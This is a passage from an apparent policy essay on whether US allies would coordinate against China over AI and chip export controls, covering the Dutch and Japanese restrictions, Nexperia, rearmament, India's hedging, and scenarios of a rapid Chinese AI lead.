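The declaration is not binding and contains no defence commitments. Singapore and the Gulf states also have large commercial ties with China and are reluctant to choose sides. Their signatures strongly suggest that they want American chips, but are weak evidence that they would join an embargo.

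Cooperation on chip controls has had more effect. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and the Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules further in 2023. But Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China other tools, parts and servicing, taking business from American companies that obey stricter rules. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press both countries to align their rules with American ones and, if they refused, use American authority over foreign goods that rely on American technology.

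Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, campaigns for tighter controls, but he also faults Washington for allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then, in December 2025, approving the far more powerful H200. An ally that gives up sales to China may reasonably ask why American companies can keep theirs.

China can also punish one US ally for a policy that benefits the rest. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. Although the chips were cheap and simple, European carmakers ran short of them, and within weeks, in November, the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it this control.

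Rearmament looks more like balancing. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise military and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035, though Spain objected. Most of this money is for defence against Russia, and few of the forces it pays for could fight in Asia. Japan reached its 2% target two years early. US allies in the Pacific are also building military ties with each other, which would help if the United States hesitated. An agreement that lets Japanese and Philippine troops train in each other's countries took effect in September 2025, and Australia has chosen a Japanese design for its next frigates.

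Meanwhile, American policy has strained the coalition. The tariffs of April 2025 hit almost every ally. In January 2026 President Trump threatened further tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, then dropped the threat. That month Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff in return for Chinese concessions on Canadian farm exports.

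India shows how quickly a hedging state can shift between the United States and China. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, and within days Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years. Six months later India signed the Pax Silica declaration.

Rhodium Group calls it hubris to assume that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to American technology. Doubts about American protection, including the nuclear guarantee, could lead some allies to arm themselves, as Japan is doing, and others to seek terms with Beijing. So far the main allies have hedged mostly over trade, and none has given China anything vital.

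### If the lead grew within months

All of this took years, and a fast enough advance in AI might not leave that much time. After the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2022, Japan took nine months to bring matching rules into force, and the Netherlands took nearly 11. Suppose, for illustration, that China is 10% ahead in AI capability and its lead doubles every two months. If a coalition took ten months to respond, China would be 320% ahead by then.

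Governments can move much faster when they all see the danger. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days. They could just as quickly stop selling chips to China, servicing its chipmaking machines and renting it overseas data centres. This would probably hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks. American companies could also share their best models with allied governments, though they may be reluctant to give away something so valuable.

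Unlike an invasion, a sudden Chinese lead in AI might be visible only in an intelligence report about a laboratory. Some governments would doubt the report, and they would have good reason to check it, because the United States made false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. They would also have to weigh the trade they would certainly lose by resisting against a danger they could not measure.

However, China would find it hard to gain a lead of this kind with about a tenth of the world's compute. Parrack argues that as AI does more of the research, a country with more compute can progress faster, because it can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. To pull ahead within months, China would need many more chips or a method its rivals could not quickly copy. China might find such a method, and the United States might not learn of it in time. Extra chips would be easier to notice,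 because China would have to import them or build the factories to make them.

### Would quieter gains meet less resistance?

China would probably meet less resistance if it gained power through trade and invention than if it conquered its neighbours. Huawei spent years winning contracts for mobile networks before most Western governments restricted it. Those governments were also slow to prepare for a cut in rare earth supplies, even after Japan's supply was disrupted in 2010. In both cases each purchase looked harmless, and refusing it would have meant paying more.

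Threats short of conquest also alarm other states. The United States imposed its October 2022 chip controls because of what China might do with AI, not in response to a seizure of territory. When Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China responded by restricting imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. Australia kept its policies, and in 2021 it joined AUKUS, an agreement with Britain and the United States meant to give it nuclear-powered submarines.

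Secrecy and peaceful growth would therefore help China most before it made serious demands. To dominate other states, it would eventually have to demand that they give up something vital, and even a government that had left resistance to others would then have reason to resist. By that point the coalition might be too weak, especially if its members had spent the years before selling China the machines it needed. If China's lead were only a few months, they would still have time to stop those sales.
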